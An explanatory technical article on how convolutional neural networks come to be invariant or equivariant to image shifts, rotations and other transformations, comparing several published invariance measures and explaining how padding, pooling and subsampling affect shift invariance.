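# Where convolutional networks encode invariance to image transformations, and how retraining later layers changes it

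## Convolutional networks, image transformations and data augmentation

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes the grid of numbers making up an image and computes an answer about it, most often a choice from a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". It works in steps called layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Training adjusts the numerical weights inside the layers until the network gives the right answer for most of a large set of labelled images. According to the Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), these networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Since 2021, a different design, the transformer, has taken over.

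A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after it is shifted slightly to the left, turned by ten degrees or darkened. A good classifier gives the same answer for all these copies, although nearly every pixel value has changed. So somewhere between the first layer and the last, the differences between the copies stop affecting the answer. Researchers have reported conflicting results on where this happens and whether retraining some of the layers can change it, largely because they measured different things.

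### From pixels to class scores

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The first convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, say 5 by 5 pixels by 3 colours. The layer slides each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies each of the filter's 75 weights by the value beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant. The result is a single number, called an activation. A 5-by-5 filter fits at 28 positions across the image and 28 down, so its activations form a 28-by-28 grid, called a channel or feature map. Six filters produce six channels, and each filter in the next layer extends through all six.

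A filter applies the same weights at every position in its input. Li and colleagues describe how, after training, first-layer filters often respond to edges of a particular orientation or to contrasting colours, while filters in later layers respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

Networks apply a nonlinearity between convolutions, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative activation with zero. Without it, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation. Many networks also shrink the grids, either by striding (moving the filter two or more pixels at a time) or by pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small window. For example, 2 by 2 windows reduce a channel with the rows 1 1 2 4, 5 6 7 8, 3 2 1 0 and 1 2 3 4 to the rows 6 8 and 3 4.

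The network ends with one or more fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The last of these layers produces one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the network's prediction.

AlexNet, VGG networks and ResNets recur in the experiments on invariance. AlexNet, introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), has five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The VGG networks, from *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), use 3-by-3 filters almost throughout and reach 16 to 19 layers with weights. ResNets, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), use shortcut connections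 that add the input of a block of layers to its output, which allows them to have up to 152 layers. They end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its mean over all positions, and a single fully connected layer.

The images come mostly from four collections. MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database*, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, all scaled to a standard size and centred. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 600 images each. ImageNet has over 15 million images in roughly 22,000 categories, though most work uses a competition subset of 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Training on the small collections takes little computation, so it is practical to train many networks and compare them. The small collections are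 also unusually tidy. Because MNIST digits are centred, for example, the training set contains few shifted digits unless someone adds them.

### Transformations and data augmentation

In this field, a transformation is a change to an image that leaves its class the same. Common examples are rotations, shifts, and changes of size or colour. Whether a change qualifies depends on the classes. For example, a photograph of a frog keeps its class when turned upside down, but an image of a 6 does not, because it becomes a 9.

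Data augmentation is training on randomly transformed copies of images that keep their original labels. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on random 224-by-224 patches cut from 256-by-256-pixel images, and on mirror images of those patches. By their count, this enlarged the training set by a factor of 2,048 (32 offsets in each direction, times two for mirroring), though the copies are highly dependent on one another. They also varied the colours, since they reasoned that an object's identity doesn't change with the colour and intensity of the light. This alone cut the error rate by more than one percentage point. Simonyan and Zisserman added random rescaling for the VGG networks. The gains can be large on small datasets. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky reports an early baseline with 18% test error without augmentation and 11% with it.

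Quiroga, Ronchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained two copies of each of two simple networks, one on upright MNIST digits and the other on digits rotated by a random angle between 0° and 360°. The networks trained on upright digits lost about 55 percentage points of accuracy when tested on rotated ones. They still got about 40% right, four times the rate of guessing, partly because a 0 looks much the same at any angle. The networks trained on rotated digits lost only 1 to 2 points on upright ones. Augmentation had taught them to classify digits at any angle, but accuracy alone doesn't show how their layers do this.

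### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for an image, t for a transformation and f for whatever part of the network is under study, from the input up to some layer. In the definitions of Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, f is invariant to t if

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every image x,

so that transforming the input changes nothing at that layer. It is equivariant if there is some second transformation t', acting on the activations, such that

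f(t(x)) = t'(f(x)) for every image x.

The activations then change, but in a predictable way. Invariance is the special case in which t' does nothing.

A row of four pixels can illustrate both equivariance and invariance. The image (0, 5, 0, 0) has one bright pixel on a dark ground, and t shifts it one pixel to the right, giving (0, 0, 5, 0). A filter with weights (−1, 1) responds to a step from dark to bright. On the original image it yields (5, −5, 0), which becomes (5, 0, 0) after the ReLU. On the shifted image it yields (0, 5, −5), which becomes (0, 5, 0). The response moves one place to the right along with the bright pixel, so this layer is equivariant, with t' a shift by one. If a further layer keeps only the largest of the three activations, it gives 5 for both images, so that layer is invariant to the shift.

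The image (5, 0, 0, 0) shows why the words "for every image" matter. The filter yields (−5, 0, 0), which the ReLU turns into zeros, because the step from dark to bright lies outside the frame. Shifting the image raises the maximum from 0 to 5. Accordingly, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, describe convolutions as equivariant to shifts only "barring boundary and sampling effects".

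Although t' was the same kind of change as t in the example, it can be a different kind. We can see this by adding a second filter with the weights (1, −1), which responds to a step from bright to dark, and mirroring the image instead of shifting it. The image (0, 5, 5, 5) gives (5, 0, 0) in the first channel and zeros in the second. Its mirror image (5, 5, 5, 0) gives zeros in the first channel and (0, 0, 5) in the second. For any four-pixel image, reversing each channel and then swapping the channels gives the output for the mirror image. Lenc and Vedaldi describe this sort of reshuffling for an older, hand-designed image description based on the directions of edges.

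If f loses no information, one can always construct a t' by recovering the image from the activations, transforming it, and computing the activations again. Any layer from which the image can be recovered would then count as equivariant to every transformation. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore require t' to be simple, for instance a linear map, and to be the same for all images. Invariance alone is not enough to make a layer useful, since a layer that outputs zero for every image is invariant. A useful layer's output must stay the same when the image is transformed but still differ between a cat and a truck.

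### Why the output does not locate the invariance

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For AlexNet and most classifiers since, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over the training images. With augmentation, the images are transformed copies, but the formula is the same. The formula has no term for the activations of the inner layers, so any activations that lead to a high probability for the correct label give a low loss.

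Two small networks for the four-pixel image can produce the same scores on every input but become invariant at different stages. The first starts by shifting the image sideways until the bright pixel is in the second place, so every later activation is identical for all shifted copies. The second leaves the image alone, and its response moves with the pixel through all the convolutions until the network takes the maximum just before computing the class scores. Both designs have counterparts in real networks. In their work on rotation, Quiroga and colleagues contrast networks that turn the image to a standard orientation at the start with networks that represent all orientations separately and merge them near the output.

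In a plain chain of layers, if all the activations of one layer are equal for two versions of an image, everything computed from them is equal too. Exact invariance at one layer therefore persists to the output, but an invariant output shows only that invariance arose somewhere along the chain. Real networks are at best approximately invariant, and a later layer can be less invariant than an earlier one because its weights can magnify a small remaining difference. In a ResNet, even exact invariance in the layers inside a block may not persist, because the shortcut connection can carry the difference past them.

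The predicted label is an even weaker guide to invariance than the scores. If the scores for "cat" and "dog" are 4.0 and 1.0 for an image and 2.5 and 2.0 for its rotated copy, the network predicts "cat" both times, although even its last layer is not invariant. Quiroga and colleagues note in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* that most work before 2023 measured only the final output. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) object in *SEIS* that such measures treat the network as a black box and cannot distinguish a network that has lost the information about a transformation from one that keeps it in another form.

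### The usual expectation

The common view is that early layers are equivariant and later layers invariant. Quiroga and colleagues trace this view to Lenc and Vedaldi, and reason that lower layers keep different versions of an object apart and upper layers then map them all to one class label. The network's structure makes this plausible. An activation after three layers of 3-by-3 filters depends on a patch of only 7 by 7 pixels, which is too small to recognise most objects at any angle, whereas the last layers draw on the whole image and must reduce it to a small number of scores.

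Still, the loss does not force invariance to increase with depth, even if that would be sensible, so the expectation is best treated as a hypothesis. Lenc and Vedaldi wrote in 2014 that deep convolutional networks "are deemed to build an increasing amount of invariance layer after layer", but called invariance a design aim that a given network may or may not achieve. The early evidence was mixed. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) summarises one study in which invariance rose with depth in older kinds of network, and another in which it peaked in the middle layers of convolutional networks.

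### Four questions about a layer

Researchers have tested invariance to image transformations by checking whether a layer's activations change when the image is transformed, whether they change predictably, whether the applied transformation can be identified from them, and whether the layer can become invariant with further training.

The answers to the first three questions can differ even for the four-pixel image. Suppose the second pixel is the only bright one in every original image, and its brightness varies from image to image. The table compares three quantities a network might compute from the responses of the (−1, 1) filter. The last is a sum of the responses at the three positions, weighted by 1, 2 and 3.

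| Computed quantity | Original (0, 5, 0, 0) | Shifted (0, 0, 5, 0) | Changes? | Predictable? | Reveals the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three activations | (5, 0, 0) | (0, 5, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Their maximum | 5 | 5 | No | Yes, trivially | No |
| Their weighted sum | 5 | 10 | Yes | No | No |

The weighted sum changes with every shift, so it is not invariant. However, a sum of 10 may come from a pixel of brightness 5 in the third place or one of brightness 10 in the second, so nobody can tell from the sum whether the image has been shifted. No single rule predicts the sum after the next shift either, because the 10 becomes 15 in the first case and 20 in the second. Someone who measured only how much the activations change would group this layer with the first row of the table.

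The fourth question is how retraining can change a layer. To answer it, researchers take a trained network, freeze most of its weights, retrain the chosen layers on transformed images and measure how far accuracy on such images recovers. The result depends on the frozen layers as well as the retrained ones. If retraining only the last few layers is enough to classify rotated digits, the earlier layers must already have been passing on the information needed to recognise them, even though the original network made poor use of it.

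## How the invariance of a single layer is measured

Exact invariance is too strict a standard for comparing the layers of a trained network. Rotating an image by 30° requires computing new pixel values from neighbouring ones, so almost every activation changes at least slightly. The size of each change has to be judged relative to how much the activation varies across ordinary images. A change of 0.5 is negligible for an activation that ranges from −100 to 100, but large for one that ranges from 0 to 1. Most measures therefore compare the effect of the transformation with the effect of switching to a different image. Without this comparison, a network whose activations are the same for every image can get a perfect score.

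### Normalized variance

In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023), Quiroga and colleagues define normalized variance for one activation at a time. Take n images and m transformations, run all n × m transformed images through the network, and write the activation's values into a table with one row per image and one column per transformation. For three images and three angles, the table might be:

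| | 0° | 10° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Image 2 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Image 3 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

Along a row, only the angle changes. Down a column, only the image changes.

In *Measuring (in)variances in Convolutional Networks* (2019), Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues reject the simplest measure, the variance of all nine numbers (here 19.5), because it mixes the two sources of variation. If we swap the rows and columns, the variance is still 19.5, although the activation now depends mainly on the angle.

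Normalized variance keeps the two sources apart. The first row has a mean of 5 and deviations of −1, 0 and 1. The squared deviations add up to 2, and dividing by one less than the number of values gives a variance of 1. The other rows also have a variance of 1, so the average over rows, called the transformation variance (TV), is 1. The first column (4, 9, 14) has deviations of −5, 0 and 5 and a variance of 25, as do the other two. The average over columns, called the sample variance (SV), is therefore 25. Normalized variance is the ratio

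NV = TV / SV = (mean variance of the rows) / (mean variance of the columns),

which here is 1/25, or 0.04. The table with rows and columns swapped gives 25.

Multiplying the activation by 10 multiplies both variances by 100 and leaves their ratio unchanged. When Quiroga and colleagues plotted the transformation variance by itself, it was much lower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, and much lower on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, largely because the activations differed in scale.

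A score of 0 means exact invariance. A score of 1 means the transformation changes the activation about as much as switching images does, and a table of unrelated random numbers would also score about 1. A score above 1 means the activation depends more on the transformation than on the image, and scores have no upper limit. Quiroga and colleagues acknowledge that there is no theory of approximate invariance for determining how low a score should be.

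The score is a ratio, so it can rise even when the activation varies less. Suppose an activation is (−1, 1) for two versions of one image and (−11, −9) for the same two versions of another. The rows have a variance of 2 and the columns a variance of 50, so the score is 0.04. The ReLU turns the rows into (0, 1) and (0, 0). Both average variances fall to 0.25, and the score rises to 1. A similar effect may explain why, in a simple network in the 2019 experiments, the score after each nonlinearity was always higher than after the convolution before it.

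### From activations to channels and layers

A convolutional layer with six channels of 28 by 28 positions has 4,704 activations. To score a channel, Quiroga and colleagues average the transformation variance and the sample variance separately over all its positions, then divide the first average by the second. The layer's score is the mean of its channel scores.

The measure averages TV and SV over a channel's positions before dividing, because single positions can have extreme ratios. MNIST digits sit in the centre of a black background, so an activation at the edge of a channel may hardly differ between images, yet change when a shift moves part of a digit towards it. Suppose a central position has a TV of 1 and an SV of 10, and an edge position has a TV of 0.1 and an SV of 0.001. Their ratios are 0.1 and 100, which average to about 50. Averaging the variances first gives 0.55/5.0005,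 or about 0.11, so the nearly inactive edge no longer dominates.

### The class-by-class version

The score also depends on the choice of comparison images. In the 2019 paper, Quiroga and colleagues compute a second version by scoring each class separately and averaging the results.

Suppose two cats give the rows (4, 5, 6) and (5, 6, 7), and two trucks give (14, 15, 16) and (15, 16, 17). Every row has a variance of 1. Across all four images, each column has a variance of about 34, so the score is 0.03. Within either class, each column has a variance of 0.5, so the class-by-class score is 2. The activation separates cats from trucks almost regardless of angle, but rotating a cat changes the activation more than swapping in the other cat does.

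Quiroga and colleagues computed both versions for networks trained with and without random rotations. The table shows the averages over the whole network for two of their four designs.

| Images and training | Simple network, all images | Simple network, by class | ResNet, all images | ResNet, by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, with rotations | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| MNIST, without | 0.80 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
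| CIFAR-10, with rotations | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, without | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Training with rotations lowered every score, but only slightly for the ResNet on MNIST. The class-by-class scores are higher throughout. On MNIST they are close to 1, so rotating a digit changed the typical activation about as much as replacing it with another example of the same digit.

Quiroga and colleagues conclude that the networks learn a different invariance for each class. The higher scores alone are weak evidence for this, because removing the differences between classes from the denominator would raise the ratio even in a network that treated all classes alike. Their analysis of the output layer, which scored each of the ten class probabilities separately on the images of each class, is more persuasive. In the networks trained on rotated MNIST, the probability for a given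 digit was usually most stable when the images showed that digit. The probability for the digit 1 was an exception and varied strongly whatever the image. The CIFAR-10 networks, which were right only about 70% of the time, showed no clear pattern of this kind.

### Firing rates

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, proposed an older measure that treats each activation as a detector that is either on or off. They set a threshold so that the activation exceeds it, or "fires", for 1% of random inputs. This 1% is the global firing rate, G. Next, they collect the inputs that bring the activation close to its maximum, transform each of them slightly (say, by rotations of less than 15°), and count how often the activation still fires. The result is the local firing rate, L. The score is

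S = L / G.

An activation scores 1/0.01 = 100 if it fires for every transformed copy, and 1 if it fires no more often for the copies than for random inputs. Unlike normalized variance, this score is higher for more invariant activations.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested networks trained on unlabeled natural images. Many of their transformed copies came from video, where a patch taken a few frames earlier or later shows the same object slightly shifted or turned. In a convolutional deep belief network, an early design with built-in pooling, the invariance score for objects turning in depth rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second. In networks without convolution or pooling, scores rose only modestly in later layers.

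Goodfellow and colleagues score a whole layer by averaging only its highest-scoring activations, such as the top 20%. They reason that a layer might usefully have some activations that represent an object's position, others its orientation and others its identity, and that its score shouldn't drop because the position activations respond to shifts. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a thesis, notes that this approach assumes individual neurons specialise in particular invariances. Quiroga and colleagues object that the 2009 paper gives no method for choosing the percentage, and that different transformations may need different ones. The choice can greatly affect the result. If a fifth of a layer's activations are perfectly invariant and the rest have a normalized variance of 1, the top 20% would get a perfect Goodfellow score, while the layer's mean normalized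 variance would be 0.8.

### Cosine similarity and correlation

Another approach is to compare two lists of activations directly, one from the original image and one from the transformed copy. Cosine similarity multiplies the lists u and v entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both lists:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine between two lists of activations equals 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have no overlap. It is never below 0 after a ReLU, because the activations are never negative.

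The cosine has the drawback of depending on the average size of the activations. Suppose an image produces the activations (1, 2, 3) and its transformed copy produces (1, 3, 2). The cosine is 13/14, or 0.93. If every activation is 10 higher, the lists become (11, 12, 13) and (11, 13, 12), and the cosine rises to 433/434, or 0.998, although the differences between the two lists are unchanged. Pearson correlation avoids this by subtracting each list's mean before taking the cosine, and it gives 0.5 in both cases.

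Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, tested how strongly invariance scores are related to the mean activation in a real network. They trained a 44-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and scored its invariance to 90° rotation after each block of layers, comparing each channel with its counterpart for the rotated image. The cosine scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the mean activation, compared with 0.11 for the scores based on Pearson correlation. A graph of cosine scores over the layers of this network would therefore partly show where the activations are large. They also built a three-layer network by hand with rotationally symmetric filters, so it was known to be invariant, and their Pearson-based measure correctly scored it as perfectly invariant.

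Correlation does not detect a uniform increase in activations, which a change in brightness might well cause. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) have a correlation of 1. Like the cosine, correlation also does not detect a doubling of every activation. Normalized variance would detect both changes.

### Similarity relative to other images

Neither the cosine nor the correlation shows by itself whether different images also produce similar activations. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, keep the cosine but add this comparison. They place small objects on a large black canvas. T is the average similarity between an object at the left edge and the same object at another position, and U is the average similarity between an object at the left edge and a different object at that other position. Their metric is

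I = (T − U) / (1 − U).

The invariance score is 1 if moving an object doesn't change the layer's activations, and 0 if the activations for the same object in two places differ as much as those for two different objects. Biscione and Bowers introduced the comparison with different objects as a baseline because some untrained networks give nearly the same activations for every image. Without the baseline, such a network, which they describe as "being invariant to anything", would score high.

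The formula can also be written as I = 1 − (1 − T)/(1 − U). The fraction is the dissimilarity that the transformation causes, divided by the dissimilarity between different images. It therefore has much the same structure as normalized variance. One difference is that U compares objects that differ in both identity and position, whereas each column of the normalized-variance table keeps the transformation fixed.

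The baseline also makes the metric less dependent on average activation than the cosine alone. In the example above, suppose a different object at the second position gives (3, 2, 1). Then T is 0.93, U is 0.71 and I is 0.75. Adding 10 to every activation raises T to 0.998 and U to 0.991 but leaves I at 0.75. Biscione and Bowers used the metric to track invariance as networks were trained further.

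Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022), apply a similar normalization to the whole list of activations that enters the classifier. They rotate each image in steps of 45°, average the resulting lists, and measure how far each list is from that average. They then divide by the typical distance between the lists for different images. The division is necessary, they explain in the appendix, because multiplying all these activations by 100 and dividing the classifier's weights by 100 leaves the network's answers unchanged but makes the undivided distance 100 times larger.

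Even with normalization, the distance measure can determine which network looks more invariant. Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary convolutional networks with networks designed to be approximately equivariant to 45° rotations. They trained ten of each on rotated MNIST digits, and all reached over 98% accuracy. Just before the classifier, the equivariant networks were more invariant by Euclidean distance, but the ordinary networks were more invariant by normalized cosine similarity. Without normalization, the order reversed again. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the equivariant networks bring rotated copies of an image closer together, while the ordinary ones push different images further apart. Either effect can improve a normalized score, but only bringing the copies closer together makes the activations more stable.

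### Constant outputs and moving patterns

Three simple cases show how much the measures can differ. A constant layer produces the same activations for every image, all positive but not all equal. An inactive unit always outputs zero. In a moving pattern, a channel's activations change from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0) when the object in the image shifts by one place.

The table gives the score each measure would produce. For the moving pattern, the normalized variance is calculated over two images, with peaks of 1 and 3, and all four possible positions. The Goodfellow score is calculated assuming that each activation fires only when the peak is at its position. The similarity scores in the last column are for a layer with several channels whose averages differ between images.

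| Measure | Perfect score | Constant layer | Inactive unit | Moving pattern, position by position | Moving pattern, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized variance | 0 | 1 (by convention) | 1 (by convention) | 2.5 | 0 |
| Goodfellow score | 100 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 100 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 1 | Undefined | 0 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 | Undefined | −0.33 | 1 |
| I | 1 | Undefined | Undefined | 0 | 1 |

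Cosine similarity and correlation give the useless constant layer a perfect score. Its normalized variance would be 0/0, which Quiroga and colleagues set to 1 as a compromise, so that a dead activation doesn't count as invariant. A layer with many dead activations can therefore look less invariant than its working activations are. The Goodfellow score uses a threshold at which an activation fires for exactly 1% of inputs, but no threshold does this for a constant activation. In such cases Goodfellow and colleagues choose a threshold that lets the activation fire more often. A constant activation then fires for every input, so L, G and the score are all 1.

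Real networks can come close to giving the same output for every input. Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random weights had more stable class probabilities under rotation than trained networks, including those designed for rotation. They suspect that an untrained network is insensitive to its input. The same random networks were the least invariant just before the classifier, where the measure divides by the distance between different images.

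The last two columns show that averaging each channel over its positions can change a layer's score from poor to perfect. For the image with a peak of 1, the first position takes the values 1, 0, 0 and 0 as the object moves, a variance of 0.25. For the image with a peak of 3, the variance is 2.25, so the transformation variance, the mean of the two, is 1.25. The sample variance is only 0.5, because this activation is zero for both images at three of the four object positions. Dividing the transformation variance by the sample variance gives a score of 2.5. The channel's average, however, is 0.25 for the first image and 0.75 for the second wherever the object is, so the averaged channel scores 0.

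Averaging activations over positions before computing the score can reverse the order of two layers. Suppose a second layer has a channel in which all four positions behave like the activation in the first table of this section, with a score of 0.04. Scored position by position, this channel looks far more invariant than the moving pattern, which scores 2.5. After averaging, the channel still scores 0.04, but the moving pattern scores 0 and so looks more invariant. Normalized variance for channels is a position-by-position measure, because it averages the variances over positions, not the activations.

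Anyone comparing layers therefore needs to know whether a score comes from before or after global average pooling. Bruintjes and colleagues report the pooled activations separately for this reason. Averaging removes only information about where a filter responded. If a 90° rotation turns vertical edges into horizontal ones, the response may move to another channel, which changes the channel averages.

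Scoring activations one at a time also misses invariance that exists only in combinations of activations. If a rotation changes two activations from (3, 4) to (4, 3), each of them changes, but their sum is 7 both times, and the next layer could compute that sum. Lin and colleagues criticise measures that average over separate units or channels for missing this kind of invariance. Their subspace scores compare a layer's activations jointly, as does the method in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026).

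A layer's invariance score can also depend on activations that don't affect the network's answer. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with a representation made of two parts, only one of which the classifier uses. Changing the unused part produced moderate to large changes in the measured invariance to flips and crops on CIFAR-10 but left every class score unchanged.

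### Testing the measures on trained networks

Nobody knows the true invariance of the inner layers of an ordinary trained network, so researchers can only test a measure of it indirectly. Quiroga and colleagues (2023) trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with increasingly strong augmentation, starting from none, in separate series for rotations, changes of size and shifts. They then scored every network on the strongest set of transformations. Augmentation restores most of the accuracy that networks otherwise lose on transformed images, so a good measure should show more invariance in networks trained with more augmentation.

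Normalized variance fell as the augmentation grew, so it passed this test. The drop was mostly in the fully connected layers and occasionally in the last convolutional ones. The test is therefore good evidence that the measure detects learned invariance near the output. It is less informative about early layers, because the network can answer accurately without changes to those layers.

The Goodfellow score did not show the expected trend, and in many cases it indicated less invariance in networks trained with augmentation. However, the 2023 version that Quiroga and colleagues describe averages the local firing rate over transformed copies of all images, while the 2009 original computes it only around inputs that strongly activate a unit. As written, the 2023 version gives a score of about 1 to a perfectly invariant unit, because that unit fires for the same share of transformed images as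 of original ones. It also gives about 1 to a unit that fires for entirely different images after each rotation, as long as the number of images stays the same. Quiroga and colleagues also estimated the firing threshold from a normal distribution to save memory. Their printed formula puts 1% of values below the threshold, where the original puts 1% above it, though this may be only a misprint. Either way, the result is stronger evidence against their adaptation than against the original score.

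They also tried analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether several groups have the same mean. Here the groups are the table's columns, one per transformation. The test rejected invariance for almost every activation. This is unsurprising, because with so much data the test detects even very small differences between means. In the first table of this section, the column means are 9, 10 and 11. The test statistic is the number of images times the variance of these means, divided by the average variance within columns. With three images it is 3 × 1/25 = 0.12, far too small to reject invariance. With 10,000 images that followed the same pattern, it would be 400, easily large enough to reject invariance, while normalized variance would still be 0.04.

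ANOVA can also miss large changes that cancel out. If a transformation changes the activation for one image from 0 to 10 and for another from 10 to 0, the mean is 5 both before and after, so ANOVA finds no difference, while normalized variance gives 1.

Normalized variance needs fairly little data. With 24 images and 24 transformations, the scores were within 10.6% of those from 2,304 of each, and with 385 of each they were within 1.5%. Quiroga and colleagues trained 30 copies of the same network from different random starting weights, and each layer's average scores hardly differed between them. The scores did change with the dataset and the type of transformation, so a result for rotated digits may not hold for shifted photographs.

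## What convolution, pooling and striding provide without training

Some of a network's invariance might come from its design, whatever its weights. A well-known argument holds that design alone is enough to make a network invariant to shifts. Convolution is equivariant to shifts, so when an object moves, the pattern of activations moves with it. Pooling then discards the positions of the activations, and since the output depends only on the pooled activations, it stays the same.

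Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace this reasoning to Kunihiko Fukushima. He wrote in the 1980s that the final response of the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks, is "not affected by the shift in position of the stimulus pattern at all".

Azulay and Weiss also prove that, if no layer skips any positions, the sum of a channel's activations over all positions stays the same when the image moves. Let r(x) be the channel's activation at position x. If the image moves by d, the activation at x becomes r(x − d), which changes the order of the terms in the sum but not the total. The proof works for any image and any weights, including random ones.

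Most real networks don't meet its conditions. Images have borders, and both striding and pooling skip positions. Networks such as AlexNet and VGG also end in fully connected layers, which can treat each position differently.

### Image borders

Most networks pad the image with zeros so that filters can be centred on the edge pixels. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed that this padding lets a network detect where an object is. For example, a filter with weights (1, 0, 0) copies the value of each pixel's left-hand neighbour. On a row of four pixels, it turns (5, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 5, 0, 0), but it turns (0, 0, 0, 5) into all zeros because the copy would land outside the frame. The maximum over all positions is 5 for the first image and 0 for the second, so the output depends on the object's position even after global pooling.

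In Kayhan and van Gemert's simplest experiment, a network with one 5-by-5 filter and global max pooling learned to tell perfectly whether a picture was in the top-left or bottom-right corner. A shift-invariant network could only have guessed. They then added black borders to test how far from the edge this ability extends. A ResNet with 18 layers could still tell the two locations apart 128 pixels from the edge, which is farther than the 112 pixels that separate the center of a standard 224-by-224 input from its nearest edge. Networks with random convolutional weights could do this only relatively close to the edge, so the design provides some information about position even without training. Networks trained on ImageNet could do it farther away.

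Another experiment tested whether networks use position when the task doesn't require it. The two classes were "red block left of green block" and "green block left of red block". In the training images, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. The table shows accuracy on test images that kept this arrangement and on test images that reversed it.

| Treatment of the border | Same arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
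|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Padding with pixels from the opposite side | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Enough zeros for every weight to meet every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With the first two treatments, the networks learned the vertical position instead of the order of the colours. The last treatment also fixes the four-pixel example, because it adds an output position where the copied 5 can land.

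The same fix helped less on photographs. Kayhan and van Gemert measured consistency, which is how often a network predicts the same class for two differently shifted copies of an image. The extra zeros raised consistency from 86.4% to 88.4% for the 18-layer ResNet, so borders explain only a small part of the inconsistency.

### Subsampling

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example of the effect of a stride of 2. Keeping the larger value in each successive pair of the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) gives (0, 1, 0, 1). Shifting the row one place to the right, with the last value moved to the front, gives (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1), and the same operation then produces (1, 1, 1, 1). No shift turns one output into the other, so the operation is not equivariant to shifts. Applying global average pooling afterwards does not make the result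 invariant, because the two outputs have averages of 0.5 and 1.

Zhang separates max pooling into two steps. The first, which is equivariant, takes the maximum of every pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs. For the original row, this gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1). The second step, subsampling, keeps every other value, starting with the first. After the shift, those positions hold the values that were discarded from the original row.

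Shifting the input by two places only moves the output by one place, giving (1, 0, 1, 0). A network that halves its grids five times is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, or one in 1,024 of all combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts. Azulay and Weiss give a combined downsampling factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, another ImageNet network, which makes it equivariant to only one in 3,600 shifts.

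Zhang observed this loss inside a 13-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. Both the shifts and the convolutions wrapped around the image, so borders had no effect. For each layer, Zhang compared the activations for a shifted image with the shifted activations for the original. They matched perfectly up to the first subsampling step. After that step, they matched only for even shifts, and each later subsampling step doubled the spacing between shifts that still gave a perfect match.

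Signal processing calls this problem aliasing. When samples are too far apart to record fine detail, the detail shows up as a false coarser pattern, as when wheels in a film seem to turn backwards. By the sampling theorem, samples determine a signal fully if they are taken at least twice as often as its fastest component repeats. Azulay and Weiss apply this to channels. If the channel is smooth enough, each skipped activation is a weighted sum of the kept ones:

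r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the kept positions and B gives the weights. Summing over all x shows that the total over every position is a constant times the total over the kept positions. The first total does not change when the image shifts, so neither does the second. Subsampling followed by global average pooling can therefore be invariant, but only if the channels are smooth.

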